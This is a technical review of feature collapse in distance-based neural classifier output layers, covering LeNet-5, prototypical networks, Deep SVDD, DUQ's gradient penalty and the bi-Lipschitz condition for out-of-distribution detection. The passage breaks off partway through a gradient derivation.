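# Feature collapse in distance-based output layers of neural classifiers and the methods used to prevent it

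## How distance-based output layers work and what it means for features to collapse

A neural classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this in two stages. The feature extractor, which makes up most of the network, turns the input x into a vector of numbers f(x), called the features, and the output layer turns the features into a score for each class. Feature collapse is a failure in which the feature extractor gives quite different inputs the same, or nearly the same, features. It does most harm when the output layer works by distance, because the position of the features is then the only evidence of whether an input is familiar.

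Researchers build distance-based output layers because deployed classifiers can receive kinds of input that were absent from their training data. For example, a network that classifies tissue slides may receive a chest X-ray through a filing error. None of its labels is right for such an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so the network should set it aside for a person to check.

### Softmax layers and distance-based layers

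Most classifiers end in a softmax layer. It holds a weight vector β_k for each class k and converts inner products with the features into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(β_k · f(x)) / Σ_j exp(β_j · f(x))

With two classes, only the difference (β_1 − β_2) · f(x) matters. It is zero on the boundary between the classes and grows in proportion to the distance from it. A difference of 3 gives the favoured class a probability of 0.95, and a difference of 10 gives it more than 0.9999. As Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, softmax confidence therefore depends on how far the features are from a decision boundary, not from the training data, so features far from both can still receive high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution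 Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%.

A distance-based output layer stores a point e_c in feature space for each class c, the centroid, and scores the class by how near the features fall to it. The usual score is a radial basis function, or RBF kernel:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖f(x) − e_c‖² / 2s²)

The score is 1 when the features sit on the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale s. With s = 1, features at distance 1 score 0.61, at distance 2 they score 0.14, and at distance 4 about 0.0003. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and therefore the nearest centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, which means that no class fits. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic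 Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) revived this old design in a method called DUQ, which measures uncertainty by the distance to the closest centroid. Other detectors instead use the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, or the distance to the nearest training features.

However, a low score can have more than one cause. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues that an ambiguous but ordinary input, such as a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8, can land between two centroids. Because the kernel decays exponentially, the input then scores low for both classes, just as an input unlike the training data would. The DUQ paper replies that training can move the centroids close together when classes overlap, as it did in a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points.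 It concedes that DUQ has no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

### Measuring detection

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and then compute its uncertainty score on two test sets, one from the same source and one from a different source. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, for instance, trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and used the handwritten digits of MNIST as OOD inputs. In practice, a detector needs a threshold above which it rejects an input, but the standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

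AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on that noise, since real digits mostly received even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that the measure is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, though its AUROC may be excellent.

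### Three meanings of collapse

The literature uses the word "collapse" for three different events, and evidence about one of them often says little about another.

The most drastic form of collapse is the trivial solution, in which the feature extractor maps every input to the same point. It can occur in networks that learn from a single class of normal examples by pulling all their features towards one stored centre c, because outputting c for every input brings the loss to zero even though the network has learned nothing. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this feature map collapse, while *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) calls it hypersphere collapse or mode collapse. As *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains, the distance to the centre is then the same for every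 input, so the detector cannot use it to tell anomalies from normal examples. A classifier with several classes is at less risk if its loss also pushes features away from the wrong centroids, because a single point cannot be close to the right centroid and far from the wrong ones for inputs of every class.

Within-class concentration is milder and very common. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their mean μ_c, so the within-class covariance, the average of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over the training set, shrinks towards zero. This is one of the properties of neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) calls it "Feature Collapse", but van Amersfoort and colleagues had used that name in 2020 for the mapping of OOD inputs onto the features of in-distribution ones. That mapping, rather than within-class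 concentration, makes a distance-based detector fail.

The features of each class can concentrate without OOD inputs being mapped near them. Within-class covariance depends only on training inputs, which by definition include no OOD inputs. Suppose a feature extractor maps every cat picture to one point, every truck picture to a second point, and everything else far away. Its classes are as concentrated as possible, and its AUROC for detecting OOD inputs is 1. Real networks sometimes come fairly close to this pattern. The detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) relies on the observation that in-distribution features form clusters while OOD features deviate from them.

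A direct test is to tighten the clusters on purpose. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained image classifiers with and without a loss term that makes each class's features more compact. The extra term lowered the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Ray's detector includes a small network trained partly on images from one of those OOD sets, which inflates both scores, so only the difference of about 0.012 is informative. If the OOD inputs had ended up inside the tighter clusters, the score would have fallen much further.

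The two events can still share a cause. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied eight datasets that each contain only one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. In six of them, training reduced the 2,048-dimensional features to roughly as many effective dimensions as there were classes. They prove that distance scores lose their power if OOD features also have almost no component outside this small class subspace and resemble the training features inside it. Their measurements only partly meet that condition. In 28 of 30 train-and-test splits of these six datasets, OOD features kept more energy outside the subspace than in-distribution features did. Training probably weakened, but did not erase, the directions that distinguish OOD inputs.

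### How training discards a feature

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use an example with two input variables to show why a network might map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. They draw x1 and x2 independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, label each point by the sign of x1, and flip a few labels at random. The best possible classifier predicts sign(x1), and x2 carries no information about the label.

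Suppose the feature extractor computes f(x1, x2) = sign(x1), with centroids at +1 and −1. The ordinary input (1, 0) has feature 1, so it lies at distance zero from the centroid at +1 and scores 1. The input (1, 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data, but it has the same feature, distance and score. No output layer can separate the two inputs, because it receives the same number for both.

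A different feature extractor, f(x1, x2) = (sign(x1), x2), would have kept the difference. Its centroids lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it makes the same predictions, and it places (1, 1000) at distance 1,000 from the nearest centroid. But a loss that pulls features towards centroids favours the extractor that drops x2. A training point with x2 = 1 scores 1 if x2 is dropped and only 0.61 (with s = 1) if x2 is kept. A distance-based layer can therefore encourage the collapse that undermines it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with street-view house numbers as OOD inputs, their distance-based network without any protection against collapse reached an AUROC of 0.861, below the 0.906 of an ordinary softmax network. They attribute this to the variety within each class, which encourages the network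 to map diverse pictures to one centroid during training.

Feature collapse can occur even when the features of each class are spread out. In this example, f(x1, x2) = x1 spreads the features of each class along half of the number line, but it maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same value.

The authors note that whether the classifier should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the features represent. An extremely abnormal x2 deserves attention if x1 and x2 are medical measurements, but a classifier is right to ignore x2 if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which changes should count. The designer has to supply that knowledge, for example by choosing a network that disregards shifts in an object's position.

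The same effect occurs with real images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling those three classes apart doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

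A poor AUROC can have causes other than collapse. Li and colleagues separate two sources of error in larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. To measure how much OOD information the features retained, they trained a linear classifier directly on in-distribution and OOD features, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier made errors on hard OOD sets, which they attribute to indistinguishable features. (A nonlinear classifier might have separated some of them, so the estimate is an upper limit on the information lost.) Much of the remaining error arose because many irrelevant directions obscured real differences between the features. Keeping only the most useful directions, chosen using the OOD data, raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. The useful directions for one OOD set did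 not carry over to others.

The two-feature example has a general form. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) split an input into class features, which determine the label within the training data, and domain features, which identify the sort of image and are independent of the class features. They assume that training finds the most compressed description z of the input that still predicts the label, and prove that z then shares no information with the domain features. For example, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a classifier tell one disease from another, so such training would discard that information, even though it would help the classifier detect that a photograph of a truck doesn't belong.

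It is less clear how far real training goes in this direction. Averaged over ten datasets that each contain one kind of image, a fine-tuned network with a nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.911 on images of other kinds. A general-purpose network not trained on these datasets reached 0.996. That gap fits the theory, but 0.911 is also far above chance, so the fine-tuned features must have kept much of the domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information loss directly. Compression is also an idealisation of training. The loss does not constrain what the feature extractor does with inputs that never occur in the training data, so collapse is one of many outcomes it permits.

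### Sensitivity, smoothness and the bi-Lipschitz condition

If the labels don't determine whether features collapse, a natural remedy is to constrain the feature extractor directly. A distance-based layer alone is not enough, as a small experiment in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates. They trained four networks on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each combination of ordinary or constrained features with an ordinary or distance-based output layer. The network with ordinary features and a distance-based layer remained confident in places far from the data, especially near the out-of-distribution points. The network with constrained features and an ordinary output layer also remained confident far away. Only the network with both changes became uncertain away from the crescents.

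The constraint has two parts. Sensitivity means that the features change when the input changes. Smoothness means that a small change in the input cannot cause a large jump in the features. Together they make up the bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L1 · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, x′)

Here d is a measure of distance between inputs, and L1 and L2 are fixed positive numbers. The right-hand inequality limits how much f can stretch a distance, and the left-hand one limits how much f can shrink it.

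Only the left-hand inequality, the lower bound, prevents collapse. The constant function f(x) = c, the trivial solution from above, is perfectly smooth but completely collapsed. The distance between any two of its outputs is zero, which satisfies the upper bound L2 · d(x, x′) for every choice of L2 but violates the lower bound L1 · d(x, x′) for any two distinct inputs whenever L1 is positive. The extractor that dropped x2 also violates the lower bound, because it gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same features when they should be at least 1,000 · L1 apart. Smoothness is still needed to keep a new picture of a cat near the training pictures it resembles. Without it, the distances would mean little for ordinary inputs either.

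van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, make the difference visible in two dimensions. They trained networks to separate two round clouds of points and then traced where a grid of unrelated points ended up. The unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an empty region landed among the features of one class. A network with constraints that encourage the bi-Lipschitz condition kept the relative positions. In a larger test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they attached the same distance-sensitive output to two feature extractors. The unconstrained one classified 93.6% of pictures correctly and detected OOD inputs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. The constrained one reached 0.959. The two extractors also had different architectures, so the constraint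 cannot claim all of the gain, but the first result shows that high accuracy is no protection against collapse.

When the score is the distance to a centroid, the lower bound can guarantee that an input falls outside a class's cluster only if the input lies farther from every training example of the class than any two of those examples lie from each other. If an input x is at least r away from every training input of the class, and the class's training features all lie within δ of their centroid, then by the triangle inequality f(x) is at least L1 · r − δ from the centroid. This quantity must exceed δ to ensure that x falls outside the cluster. But the lower bound also keeps the training features apart. If the two most dissimilar members of the class are D apart, their features are at least L1 · D apart, so δ is at least half of that, and r must therefore be greater than D. The input (1,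 1000) easily meets this condition, but a photograph of a dog may not if d compares images pixel by pixel, since two photographs of cats can differ as much as a photograph of a dog and one of a cat.

The effect of the lower bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of d. Liu and colleagues intend a distance that tracks meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in sense. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) argue, in effect, that such a distance is hard to choose for complex data, and that the common methods fall back on the straight-line distance between inputs. With that distance, the lower bound forces the features to change whenever the input changes, even if only the temperature on the distant planet is different, and this can make accurate classification harder.

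The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible images when the feature extractor reduces the dimension of its input. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, which ResNet-18, a common feature extractor, reduces to 512 features. Any continuous map between these dimensions sends some distinct inputs to the same point. At best, the bound holds on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, and OOD inputs may fall outside that set.

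## Collapse in early radial-basis, prototype and one-class networks (1998 to 2019)

Designers of distance-based output layers described the trivial solution in the 1990s, long before the bi-Lipschitz condition was proposed as a remedy. They found several ways to prevent it, but most constrain only the network's behavior on its training examples.

### LeNet-5 and the trivial solution

van Amersfoort and colleagues credit Yann LeCun's group with the first distance-based output on a convolutional network, a network that applies the same small filters at every position in an image. This was LeNet-5, which read handwritten characters in 1998. Its feature extractor turned a picture of 32 × 32 pixels into 84 features, and its output layer computed the squared distance from those features to one centroid per class:

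D_k(x) = ‖f(x) − e_k‖²

A large D_k means that class k fits badly. The designers chose the centroids by hand, each with 84 values of +1 or −1 that form a stylised drawing of the character on a 7 × 12 grid. Characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, therefore have nearby centroids, and a later step can use context to choose between them. The designers also expected the layer to help reject images that are not characters, since atypical patterns would probably fall outside the region around each centroid.

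The simplest loss for such a layer is the average of D_y over the training examples, where y is the correct class. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition", the 1998 paper on LeNet-5, points out that this loss has a trivial solution if training can also move the centroids. In that solution, every centroid equals the same vector v, and the weights make f(x) = v for every input. D_y is then zero for every example, which is the lowest possible loss because a squared distance cannot be negative, but the network ignores its input and gives all classes the same score.

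One way to prevent collapse is to fix the centroids at different points. Suppose two equally common classes have centroids that differ in 20 of their 84 values. The best constant output lies halfway between the centroids and gives a loss of 20 per example, while an output that matches the correct centroid gives a loss of zero. LeNet-5 kept its centroids fixed, at least initially, and misclassified 0.95% of the MNIST test digits.

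The other way out is a loss that also pushes the features away from the wrong centroids:

L = D_y + log(e^(−j) + Σ_k e^(−D_k))

Here j is a positive constant. If all features and centroids coincide, every D_k is zero, and with ten classes the loss is at least log 10, or 2.30. If the features coincide with the correct centroid and the other centroids are far away, the loss is close to log(1 + e^(−j)), which is always below 0.70. The constant e^(−j) also acts as a "rubbish" class, whose probability approaches 1 when the features are far from every centroid. An unfamiliar picture is classed as rubbish only if its features are far from every centroid, which the loss does not ensure.

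Softmax layers soon replaced this design. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to saturating gradients and unstable centroids. A loss computed directly from the RBF kernel K, such as (1 − K)², saturates at large distances. With a length scale of 1, the kernel's slope is 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.00002 at distance 5, so the examples that need the largest correction receive almost none. A loss of −log K avoids this problem because its slope grows with distance. LeNet-5's squared distances did not saturate either, but its last feature layer squashed values into a limited range. Its designers placed the centroids at ±1, well inside that range, partly to keep training away from the ends, where the squashing function is flat.

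Centroids become unstable when training updates them and the features at the same time, because each must keep adjusting to changes in the other. DUQ later addressed this instability by making the centroids follow a moving average of the features, and it also used a logarithmic loss.

### Centre loss and prototypical networks

Distances to class points came back into use for tasks where the test classes are absent from the training data, such as face recognition, where a system has to compare people it was never trained on. *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a centre loss to cluster each person's features more tightly than softmax training does. The loss is half the sum of ‖f(x) − e_y‖² over the training examples, and the centroids move towards the average features of each class. Apart from scaling, this is the 1998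 loss with movable centroids, and it has the same trivial solution. Wen and colleagues note that, used alone, it shrinks the features and centroids to zero.

They therefore add it, with a small weight, to an ordinary softmax loss. If the features were constant, the softmax layer could only guess from class frequencies, which would give a very high loss with thousands of people in the training set. On 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the added term raised accuracy at deciding whether two pictures show the same person from 97.37% to 99.28%.

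None of the people in that test appeared in the training data, so tighter clusters for training identities went together with better separation of new people, perhaps because distinguishing some 17,000 training identities requires features that vary across faces in general. However, the test compared new faces only with each other. It did not measure whether they fall close to the centroid of a training identity, which is closer to what Ray's 2026 test of a compactness term examined.

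Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed a network that can classify new classes from a few examples of each. Every training step draws a set of classes and a few examples per class. The centroid of a class is the mean of its examples' features, and the network classifies further examples with a softmax over negative squared distances:

p_k = exp(−D_k) / Σ_j exp(−D_j)

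Competition between classes prevents collapse. With 20 classes, constant features give every class a probability of 1/20 and so a loss of log 20, about 3.0, while well-separated classes bring the loss close to zero. Computing the centroids from the features does not itself prevent collapse, because constant features give identical centroids.

Snell and colleagues found that training with 20 classes per step worked better than training with five, even when the test had only five. They suggest that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions, which would also favor keeping more features.

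Although these networks use distances, their probabilities do not show whether an input is far from all classes. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance:

−‖f(x) − e_k‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2e_k · f(x) − ‖e_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2e_k and biases −‖e_k‖². For example, with centroids at −1 and +1, a feature of 1 gives the second class a probability of 0.982. A feature of 100 raises that probability to almost 1, even though it is 99 units from that class's centroid. An OOD detector therefore has to use the distances themselves, or add something like LeNet-5's rubbish class.

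### Deep SVDD

In anomaly detection, the training data often contain only one class of normal examples, so there are no wrong classes to push away. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) for this setting. It trains a network to map the normal examples close to a centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

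The second term penalises large weights W_l in each layer l. After training, the anomaly score of an input is ‖f(x) − c‖². The idea is that the network must extract what the normal examples have in common to bring them all close to c, so anomalies, which lack those common features, will land farther away.

Fixing a single centre does not prevent collapse, because a constant output can match it exactly. The network must also be unable to produce that output. Ruff and colleagues prove three results about when a network can produce it.

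1. If all weights are zero, the network gives the same output c₀ for every input. If c = c₀, both terms of the loss are zero, so this is an optimal solution. Training must therefore not choose c, and c must differ from c₀. For a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), and no bias terms, c₀ is the zero vector. Ruff and colleagues set c to the mean of the features that the network produces before training, and then keep it fixed.

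2. A bias term is a trainable number that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. If a hidden layer has bias terms, training can set that layer's weights to zero, so that its output depends only on the biases. Later layers can then turn this constant into c. (The proof ignores the penalty on weights and assumes that these layers can produce c.) Deep SVDD networks should therefore have no bias terms.

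3. A bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid, can imitate a bias term. Suppose one input to a sigmoid unit is at least 0.1 for every training example. With a weight of 100 on that input and zero on the others, the unit outputs more than 0.9999 every time, which gives the next layer a practically constant input. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend ReLU and other functions that are unbounded or bounded only by zero.

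The rules help because doubling the input to a network built only from weights and ReLU units doubles its output, so the network cannot give the same non-zero output for all possible inputs. It may still do so for all the inputs it receives. If preprocessing gave every picture the same non-zero average brightness, a unit that added up the pixels would output the same number each time and could serve as a bias term. The three results show ways a network can collapse, but do not prove that there are no others.

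Ruff and colleagues also describe a soft-boundary version, which fits a sphere around c and lets some training examples fall outside it. A fourth result shows that a parameter ν limits the share of training examples outside the sphere, so ν = 0.1 allows at most 10%. This limit applies only to training examples and doesn't determine where anomalies fall.

"Deep One-Class Classification" tested Deep SVDD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, taking each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Averaged over the ten digits, Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.913 for the older SVDD method, which uses a fixed kernel instead of a learned feature extractor. On CIFAR-10 both averaged 0.648. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.508, close to guessing, even though the network followed all the rules for preventing collapse. The older method scored only 0.500 on birds, so this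 result doesn't prove that training discarded the relevant features.

Even when a network avoids a constant output, it can still map anomalies close to the centre. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that the sphere may contain large regions without any normal examples. An anomaly that lands in one of these regions still receives a low anomaly score.

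### Later remedies for one-class networks

The design rules limit the choice of network and do not always work. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Penny Chong and colleagues report that standard Deep SVDD still collapsed to a single point at high learning rates. At a low learning rate, bias terms did little harm. On the CIFAR-10 task, a network with bias terms and no other protection scored 0.677, against 0.679 for the standard version. The network with bias terms could have collapsed to the trivial solution, but apparently had not done so before Chong and colleagues selected the best version on validation data.

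Chong and colleagues propose two additions to the loss that would make the rules unnecessary. The first attaches a temporary linear layer to the features and trains it to predict random binary labels, redrawn at every step. They argue that a classifier keeps features apart along the direction it uses, so random labels should keep them apart along constantly changing directions. But no network can predict such labels better than by guessing, and a network with constant features can guess equally well. The average loss is log 2 in either case, so the added term doesn't penalize the trivial solution more than any other. Any benefit must come from the noise it adds to training.

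The second addition is a penalty that applies when the variance of the features within a training batch falls below a threshold. Collapse then increases the loss as long as the threshold stays in place. A fixed threshold prevented collapse in preliminary tests but could severely hinder learning, so the threshold was lowered tenfold every three epochs, or passes through the training data. Both versions still collapsed at high learning rates. At low rates, the random labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured strokes drawn over them from 0.857 to 0.913, while the variance penalty made almost no difference (0.860).

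Another approach is to train with a few labelled anomalies. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) adds a term proportional to 1/‖f(x) − c‖² to the Deep SVDD loss for each labelled anomaly. This term is infinite if the features equal c. The network can still produce a constant output a short distance from c, and the loss of that output depends on the proportion of anomalies. If n normal examples and m anomalies have equal weight, the best constant output has an average loss of 2√(nm)/(n + m). That is 0.60 when 10% of the examples are anomalies, but only 0.06 when 0.1% are. This may explain why, as *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) reports, enough labelled anomalies prevent collapse in practice, although no result specifies how many are needed. The experiments in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* still followed Deep SVDD's design rules.

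Training with labelled anomalies can also help a network detect other kinds of anomaly. Chong and colleagues trained and validated a network with pictures that had strokes drawn over them as the labelled anomalies, then tested it on pictures cut into four blocks and shuffled. On one dataset of photographs, it scored 0.867, against 0.656 for standard Deep SVDD without labelled anomalies. Both kinds of anomaly are artificial distortions of the same photographs, so the result may not extend to pictures of unfamiliar objects.

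*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) removes the trivial solution, in which every input maps to the same point, by using an invertible network that scales volumes by the same factor everywhere. Standard maximum-likelihood training of this network minimises the Deep SVDD distance minus the logarithm of that factor. In one dimension, with centre c = 0 and data of mean 0 and variance 1, the map f(x) = ax has a loss of a² − log a. This loss is lowest at a = 0.71 and goes to infinity as a approaches zero, which prevents training from shrinking all the data to a point.

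Of the remedies so far, only making the network invertible would stop it from ignoring x2 in the two-variable example, although an invertible network can still give different inputs features that are close together. The extractor f(x1, x2) = sign(x1) gives zero loss with fixed centroids at ±1, and a scaled-up version also satisfies losses that push wrong classes away, including the softmax losses of Wen and Snell and their colleagues. The extractor f(x1, x2) = x1 needs no bias terms and can easily exceed a variance threshold. Both extractors give (1, 1000) the same features as a familiar input, so it can still land on a centroid. Labelled anomalies would help only if some of them had unusual values of x2.

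### What trained classifiers ignore

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible image classifier to show how much information a trained classifier can leave unused. The final layer has as many values as the input, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000, as the ImageNet class scores. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

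Since the network is invertible, any set of final values corresponds to an image. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores of one picture with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 classes. They got nearly the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by gradually changing one picture until its scores matched another's.

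These images are artificial, and the match is in the class scores rather than in the features before the output layer. A distance computed from the ResNet's features might still have separated the images. The experiment shows that the output can stay the same when the content changes completely, but not how often natural OOD inputs produce features like those of the training data.

In a similar network trained on MNIST, the unused values were enough to identify the label on their own, unlike x2 in the earlier example. A second classifier that received only these values misread 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that the original classifier ignored them because the standard loss trains a network to predict the label but not to use all the evidence.

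One test of this explanation added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misread 73.8% of the digits at test time, when the pixel was missing. The network had largely ignored the digits' shapes because the pixel was enough to identify them during training.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained the invertible network against an adversary that predicts the label from the unused values. This reduced the network's error in the missing-pixel test from 57.1% to 34.7%. On ordinary MNIST, a classifier that received only the unused values now misclassified 27.7% of the digits, up from 0.34%. Its accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the unused values retained much of the label information. The method also discourages the network only from leaving label information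 unused, so a variable such as x2, which carries no information about the label, can stay among the unused values, and the class scores will not show that it is abnormal.

Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to keep their predictions under small perturbations were more likely than ordinary classifiers to keep the same prediction when the input's true class had changed.

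## The gradient penalty in deterministic uncertainty quantification (2020)

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) combines a distance-based output with a more stable training procedure than LeNet-5's. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a gradient penalty to prevent feature collapse. The penalty constrains how the class scores change when the input changes, whereas most earlier remedies constrained only where the network maps the training examples.

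### The classifier and its loss

DUQ multiplies the features f(x) by a matrix W_c that belongs to class c and compares the result with the centroid e_c:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2ns²)

Here n is the number of values in a centroid, so dividing by n turns the squared distance into an average per coordinate. With s = 0.1, the length scale used for images in the 2020 paper, K_c is 0.61 when the root-mean-square difference from the centroid is 0.1 per coordinate. For n = 512, this is a Euclidean distance of about 2.3. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the uncertainty score as 1 − max_c K_c, so that it rises with uncertainty.

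The class matrices let the feature extractor keep a property that matters for only some classes, because the matrices of the other classes can discard it. The 2020 paper predicts that this will reduce collapse, but the information can still be lost later, in the matrices themselves. In the earlier two-variable example, the extractor could keep both x1 and x2 while the matrices of both classes dropped x2, and the input (1, 1000) would still get a score of 1. The matrices also add many weights. Ten classes with 512 × 512 matrices need 2.6 million, and a thousand classes would need 262 million.

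The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the correct class, −log K_c is the average squared difference per coordinate divided by 2s², or 50 times that difference when s = 0.1. It keeps growing with distance, so the gradient does not saturate. For a wrong class, −log(1 − K_c) is close to zero when the features are far from that centroid and goes to infinity as they approach it.

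Gradient descent changes the feature extractor and the matrices but not the centroids. Each centroid instead follows a moving average of its class's transformed features. After every minibatch, a small random batch of training examples, DUQ updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)b_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_c f(x_i)

e_c = m_c / N_c

The sum runs over the b_c examples of class c in the minibatch. In the paper, γ is between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, a minibatch's weight in the centroid halves about every 700 updates, so the centroid moves slowly and the features have a nearly fixed target. If the network's parameters stopped changing, the centroid would settle at the mean of its class.

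Together, this rule and the loss exclude the trivial solution in which f(x) is the same for every input. The moving average would then bring each e_c to the constant W_c f(x), so every K_c would equal 1 and the loss terms for the wrong classes would be infinite.

But in the 2020 experiments, the centroids moved further away with every minibatch and never settled. A likely reason is that the wrong-class terms never quite reach zero, so spreading the features further apart always lowers the loss a little. Weight decay, a small penalty on the squared size of the feature extractor's weights, stops this drift.

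With these changes and no gradient penalty, DUQ was as accurate as a softmax network with the same feature extractor. Both reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST, and on CIFAR-10 DUQ reached 94.2% and the softmax network 94.1%. The distance-based output therefore no longer reduced accuracy, but this loss does not constrain the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

### One-sided and two-sided penalties

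The gradient of a function with respect to its input, written ∇_x, lists how fast the function changes as each input value changes. Its length is the rate of change in the steepest direction. For each training input, DUQ adds the following term to the loss:

λ (‖∇_x Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The gradient penalty is zero only when the gradient of the summed kernel scores has length 1, and the weight λ sets its importance. The same penalty would be useless on softmax probabilities because they always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For a training example near its own centroid, the other kernel scores are usually close to zero, so the sum nearly equals the score of the correct class.

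Drucker and LeCun used a gradient penalty in 1992 to push the input gradient towards zero and improve generalisation. The version with a target of 1 comes from 2017 work on Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. DUQ uses this version to make the gradient larger where it is too small.

The penalty is called two-sided because it is positive on both sides of the target. A one-sided penalty is positive only when the gradient is too large:

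λ max(0, ‖∇_x Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)

A constant function has a gradient of zero, so its one-sided penalty is zero, while its two-sided penalty is λ. The one-sided version encourages only the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two-sided and one-sided penalties on interlocking crescents of points like those described earlier. They trained networks with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points and mapped the uncertainty over the surrounding plane. With the two-sided penalty, uncertainty was low on the crescents and high everywhere else, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, uncertainty was also low in places far from the data. The one-sided penalty gave no improvement, and regions of low uncertainty still extended outward from the crescents.

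The uncertainty map was also good only when the length scale was between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy was the same for other values. According to the paper, a Gaussian process, an older method that works directly with distances between inputs, gives a similar map. The test therefore shows that a neural network can behave this way in two dimensions, but it is weak evidence of how one would behave on images.

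### What a gradient of length 1 requires

The DUQ paper supports the lower side of the penalty with an informal argument: a gradient above zero should keep the function from becoming locally constant. The calculation below is not in the paper. It starts from the gradient of one kernel score,

∇_x K_c = −(K_c / ns²) J(x)ᵀ W_cᵀ (W_c f(x) − e_c)

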